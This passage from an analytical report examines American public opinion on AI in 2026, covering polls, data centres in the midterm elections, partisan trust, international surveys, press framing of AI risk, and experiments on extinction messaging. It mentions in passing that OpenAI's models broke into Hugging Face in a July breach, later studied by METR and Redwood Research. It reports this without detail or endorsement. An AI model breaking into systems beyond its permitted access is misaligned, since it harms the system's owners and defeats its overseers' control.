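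However, more workers in the September CBS poll expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent of voters said AI had made little difference to their lives, 26 percent said it had helped them and 20 percent said it had harmed them. Most people, then, expect the harm to come later, perhaps to somebody else. That doesn't make the fear irrational, because a graduate who will fail to find a first job next year has no harm to report yet.

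**Children's safety** might rank high too, but the published results of these polls contain no figure for it, and a poll can't measure support for an option it doesn't list. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who uses AI to prepare her lessons, told the AP that the country had to protect children and teenagers, and mentioned them before privacy.

### Did AI decide votes in November?

An opinion can be very common and still have little effect on an election. Political scientists use **salience** to mean how much an issue matters to people when they vote. The November 2026 midterms were the first large test of AI's salience, and two sets of results seem to contradict each other.

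In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said data centres were a "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose company Cygnal also questioned voters after the election, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

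Much of the gap comes from the difference between the questions. A voter can call several issues "major", including some that would never change their vote, so the 56 percent exaggerates AI's influence on the election. The 1 percent understates it, because a question about only the main reason for a vote doesn't count people who put AI second.

Other evidence is closer to Cygnal's. Voters asked to choose a single issue in the CBS News (2026) exit poll most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports the same top two issues in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters. Before the election, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

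News reports blurred the difference. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centres a "top issue". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) more carefully described them as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. Journalists also disagree about what NBC asked. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the question was about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about AI and data centres. Someone worried about their electricity bill might answer those two questions differently.

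Data centres mattered most where people could vote on them directly. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local measures counted by the election website Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Other trackers give different counts. Places that hold these votes usually already have a local dispute, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, so these results don't represent the whole country. But in the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

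People's views on AI and on local data centres are connected, but someone can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where hardly anyone works. When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

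Democrats who campaigned against data centres won some important races, including the governorship of Texas. Most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic, but many would have done so anyway in an election decided largely by views of Trump and the economy. Greg Abbott, the governor who lost in Texas, had stopped issuing new permits for data centres before election day. He may have changed sides too late, or the issue may not have decided the race.

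Voters can be unhappy about AI without treating it as a priority. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning. Respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, which have been unpopular for decades. Restricting AI would probably please most voters, but a politician who did nothing might not lose many votes.

### Parties, trust and control

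In the September AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In a YouGov poll on the pace from 29 May to 1 June, the figures were 71 and 66 percent, a much smaller gap. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails, and some Republicans may have followed him. The evidence for this is thin, because the polls used different questions and samples, and CBS found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow party.

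Ordinary Democrats and Republicans agree on more than their leaders do. Similar shares of each told AP-NORC that human control, protection for workers and technological innovation should be high priorities. Republicans cared more about competition with other countries, and Democrats cared more about the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted to restrict data centres.

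In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI.

They also disagree about who should be in charge. In Fox's December poll, the technology industry came first with 28 percent, but 61 percent chose some part of government, with 26 percent choosing state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry's lead mostly reflects that split and doesn't show that the public prefers self-regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82 percent said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

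None of these polls measures how many people think AI *can* be stopped. The nearest evidence comes from Pew. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. A person could hold these views and still believe that a competent government could stop AI.

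Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the AP that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was "going to evolve". If many voters feel this way, they may tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast without expecting any politician to slow it down, which would help explain why such a common opinion decided so few votes.

### Other countries

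Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Faverio and Kikuchi note that concern was also lower in many of the other countries.

Pew did not include China, but two other international surveys did. The accounting firm KPMG asked people in 17 countries whether they had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Axios reports the following results from the study, which KPMG published in February 2023:

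| Country | Confident in the government's ability to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| China | 86% |
| India | 70% |
| Singapore | 60% |
| United States | 49% |
| Japan | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 45% |

The survey predates GPT-4, and people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger. But the low figures for Japan and Britain show that this kind of distrust is not limited to the United States. Despite this distrust, 71 percent of people surveyed across the 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary.

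In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than China's population as a whole, which may have raised the figure but is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points.

An American president who slowed AI would therefore be doing something popular, while Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to do the same. But people can like AI products and still want limits on superintelligence. Neither KPMG nor Ipsos asked whether AI was developing too fast, so their surveys can't show whether Chinese people would support a slowdown by both countries.

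## How the press frames the danger, and what framing does

Few voters have tested a frontier model or read an incident report, so most of what they know about the dangers of AI comes from the news. Journalists choose which dangers to mention, whom to quote and what to compare AI with. Researchers call the result a frame. Some critics say the press focuses too much on the apocalypse, and others say it repeats whatever technology companies tell it.

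### How much coverage extinction gets

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed English-language news about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described negative effects of AI and sort those effects into categories. The table gives each category's share of the 16,312 articles they found. Some articles fall into more than one category.

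| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic risks alone appeared in about three and a half times as many articles as existential ones. The 7.2 percent amounts to roughly 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the AI stories the researchers collected. So extinction did not displace other topics in the news in those years. But a passing mention counts as much here as a front-page warning, which readers may remember for longer.

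The figures are also rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting about three-quarters of the articles on their list. In a test on 1,060 examples, GPT-4o put about 15 percent in a clearly wrong category, so the true share for existential risk could be noticeably higher or lower.

Existential risk appeared in somewhat more of the articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than from left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers six countries over the same period and looks more closely at American outlets. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. Right-leaning outlets worried most often about malicious use, which appeared in 43 percent of their articles,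 but many of those articles accused the government of using AI to promote left-wing ideas. So readers of different newspapers could tell a pollster that they fear the misuse of AI and mean opposite things.

Before ChatGPT, AI coverage in leading American newspapers was mostly cautious in tone and dealt more with current uses than with speculation about the future. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found this in *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Coverage has grown more negative since then, particularly in North America, according to earlier research cited in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). By contrast, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that found national pride and optimism in the coverage by China's state-aligned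 media, and almost no mention of risk.

None of these counts covers 2026. The most recent articles in Allaham and colleagues' samples appeared 21 months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Existential risk probably took up a much larger share of AI news in September 2026 than these studies found.

### Who gets quoted, and who talks of a race

The complaint about company influence has more support. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. In Britain, Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* found that most articles about AI in six news outlets over eight months took industry concerns as their starting point. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*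 (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found that business people and scientists also featured prominently in Swiss, German, British and American papers between 2020 and 2022, while ethical questions got little space.

A press that relies on industry sources will tend to match the industry's tone, whether cheerful or frightened. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own AI tools. In September 2026, however, the same kinds of people were giving the warnings.

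*Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the only one of these projects that counted how often journalists describe AI as a race. CSET searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 for four frames: competition between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common. CSET counted the theme rather than the word "race", and its data ended two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show how common the word is now.

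In a smaller preliminary analysis, CSET's *Mainframes* also found that the people in the United States who used the competition frame to spur others to action were mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, a commentary from a transatlantic policy think tank, observes that talk of an arms race usually has a political purpose, such as increasing spending. But people also use it to call for restraint, so the phrase alone doesn't show which side a speaker is on.

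### Six articles from autumn 2026

Six articles from September and November 2026 show such frames at work, though they can't represent the coverage as a whole.

The press often calls the race a **prisoner's dilemma**. The Week quotes Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal, who applied the term to Anthropic. In his account, if Anthropic slows down alone, it falls behind OpenAI. If all the American labs slow down, humanity may benefit, but the United States probably falls behind China. Higgins describes two games, one between companies and one between countries, and assumes that both have the same payoffs. The companies may be in an assurance game, but readers who hear only about the prisoner's dilemma will expect any voluntary agreement to fail.

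The introduction to the same article in The Week describes the US and China as "committed to a global AI arms race", in quotation marks, but the body shows that the Guardian wrote those words only about the American government. The introduction extends the claim to China, whose intentions experts dispute. Chebaro makes a similar leap in Arab News when he writes that both Washington and Beijing have made clear that they must press ahead. His evidence from Beijing is an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that called the AI warnings a "Cold War playbook". The editorial shows suspicion of American motives, which could make a deal harder, but it doesn't show that China is racing to build superintelligence.

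Another common image is **the genie that is out of the bottle**. Ornit Shinar, an investment executive, used the phrase in an interview with Krieger and said there was "no desire, let alone ability" to switch AI off. The image fits open-weight models, but not models that nobody has trained yet. Shinar also described a regulatory body agreed by the United States and China as "the easy part" of the solution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can control AI.

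Wendy Hall, a computer scientist also quoted in The Week, compared AI to a bull that escapes from a field and causes havoc, and said the farmer was to blame. In her comparison something dangerous is still loose, but unlike the genie, the bull has an owner who could have prevented its escape.

A third move is to treat **insiders' fear as proof**. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026), Samrat X and Sharma's analysis for the Indian news site Newslaundry, quotes Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Hinton. It concludes that there seems to be a broad consensus among leading researchers and executives that superintelligent AI may escape human control and turn against people. But these five men know one another's views, and three of them were reacting to an essay by a fourth, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. Soares writes that a risk of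 at least 10 percent has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. AI Impacts' survey is better support for this than any list of famous names, because about half of its respondents gave a figure that high.

Bregman relies on a different credential, stressing that Daniel Kokotajlo had "nothing to sell" when he made his successful forecasts in 2021. He also quotes mathematicians who were shocked and grief-stricken when OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems. Their reaction is good evidence that AI had become better at mathematics than experts expected, but they reported no sign that it would harm people.

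An insider who sincerely fears a danger may have good reasons but can still be wrong. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 were sincere and knew their field, but the accidents they feared never happened.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The opposite framing treats insiders' fear as marketing. Entrepreneur Brian Roemmele read Amodei's September essay as a sales pitch and summed up its message to investors as "buy the safety premium". Anthropic was about to sell shares, which fits his theory, as does the fact that a company advertises its product's power when it warns that the power is enormous. Shinar said that rivals suspect "regulate now" really means "lock in our lead".

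Company messages have also changed with the circumstances. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, cites Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Sixteen months later he agreed that the industry should slow down. By then his own company's models had broken into Hugging Face, so the change may have been more than a new sales pitch.

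The timing doesn't fit the marketing theory well. Amodei and Altman signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, more than three years before Anthropic's listing. If the September essay was only meant to sell shares, Amodei had little reason to publish stricter demands 11 days after the shares began trading, though a listed company still cares about its image. Investors also didn't treat the warnings as good news for the industry. Krieger reports that shares in Nvidia, AMD and ASML fell after the September essay because investors feared lower spending on chips and data centres. But those companies are suppliers, so the fall in their shares doesn't show whether Anthropic became more valuable.

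Marketing also explains some speakers better than others. It doesn't fit Coxon's resignation, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has no AI company to promote.

Zeev Farbman of Lightricks told Krieger that nobody should believe executives are serious about curbing AI if they won't give up the money to be made from it. That standard is too strict, because an executive may think that AI is dangerous and also that it would be more dangerous in a rival's hands. Farbman sells AI products too, and a slowdown might hurt his business.

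Commercial interest probably influenced when the companies spoke and which remedies they preferred, but it can't explain the whole pattern of warnings.

Even proof of a commercial motive would not settle whether the danger is real. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent before hearing from any executive. If executives would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the reader should stay at 10 percent. If they would be twice as likely to issue it when the danger was real, the reader should move to about 18 percent. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount the warning, perhaps completely, but not to go below 10 percent. The reader then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the executives' honesty, such as what METR and Redwood Research found in the transcripts of the July breach.

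Samrat X and Sharma reach the same conclusion. They suggest adding a camp to the debate for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

Commentators and publishers have motives as well, since both fear and scepticism can sell subscriptions. Zeteo, an American news site, announced Soares's essay and a sceptical reply as a pair and asked readers to buy a subscription to read both.

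### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, wrote that reply. Marx belongs to a group of critics that includes Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had objected to the pause letter of March 2023. Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the public should focus on the real harm AI causes rather than on "end-of-humanity hype". Nature's editors took a similar view in June 2023, calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their view.

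These critics argue that because attention is limited, an hour a legislator spends on hypothetical superintelligence can't go to biased hiring software or fake intimate images. They add that the distraction suits technology companies, because a company that promises to prevent a future apocalypse doesn't have to change the product it sells today.

Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks this argument into steps. For it to be true, investment must have risen, talk of extinction must have caused the rise, and the extra investment must have distracted people from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. According to the paper, companies also worry openly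 about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

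They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read differed only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

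The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
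| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not used | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not used | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines had the intended effect, but the rise of 0.28 was small, at 7 percent of the scale's range. If talk of extinction distracted people, the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so the critics can fairly claim some support from one experiment.

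The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, which might explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

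These experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines don't immediately make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. They can't show what months of such headlines would do. The participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas newspapers and parliaments have to divide limited space and time among them. If a committee has time for ten hearings and spends three on superintelligence, seven remain for everything else, even if every member worries about fraud as much as before.

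*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Researchers could test whether institutions are distracted by counting hearings, grants and articles about present harms before and after September 2026.

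### Would calling it a race change support for regulation?

American politicians often speak as if describing AI as a race with China would persuade voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China", and argues that the fear of falling behind has become a powerful way to oppose regulation. This is evidence of how politicians talk, but not of whether the framing changes voters' minds.

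No one appears to have published a direct test, which would describe AI to one group as a race with China and to another without mentioning China, then ask both about the same proposed law. In the closest study, from 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed Americans different short messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. The messages did little to change people's preferences, but the study was not about regulation and took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

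Polls that make people choose between caution and beating China measure which goal people prefer, not whether talk of a race changes that preference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't test the effect of framing either, because its experiment in seven countries compared support for rules with different features, not responses to different descriptions of AI. It found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which is a reason not to assume that the Chinese public opposes rules. People who considered AI very risky were also more supportive, but that correlation can't show that frightening people would increase support.

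### Do warnings lead to action or resignation?

Campaigners have tried to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in October 2025. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.

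Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. The researchers suggest it scored poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not examine them in the message test.

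The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would move. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist badly hurt the score for mental health. The team works for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most persuasive theme may therefore lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

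Personal stories may make distant dangers easier to imagine. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with a tool that uses AI to help people write a story about how a future risk could affect their own lives. The tool made distant risks feel closer. The researchers warn that a personal story can hide the political problem behind it, and they leave it to later studies to test whether the effect lasts.

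None of these experiments tested whether warnings about AI make people give up, but research on health campaigns suggests they could. In a 2000 review, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective about the danger. Without that belief, people tended to become defensive. Many of the articles from autumn 2026 told readers both that AI might kill them and that nobody could stop it. If AI warnings work like health warnings, that combination is the most likely to backfire.

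Researchers could test whether warnings lead people to act by giving one group a warning alone, another the same warning with a realistic way to help, and a third neither. They would have to record who actually wrote to a politician, since people often say they will and then don't.
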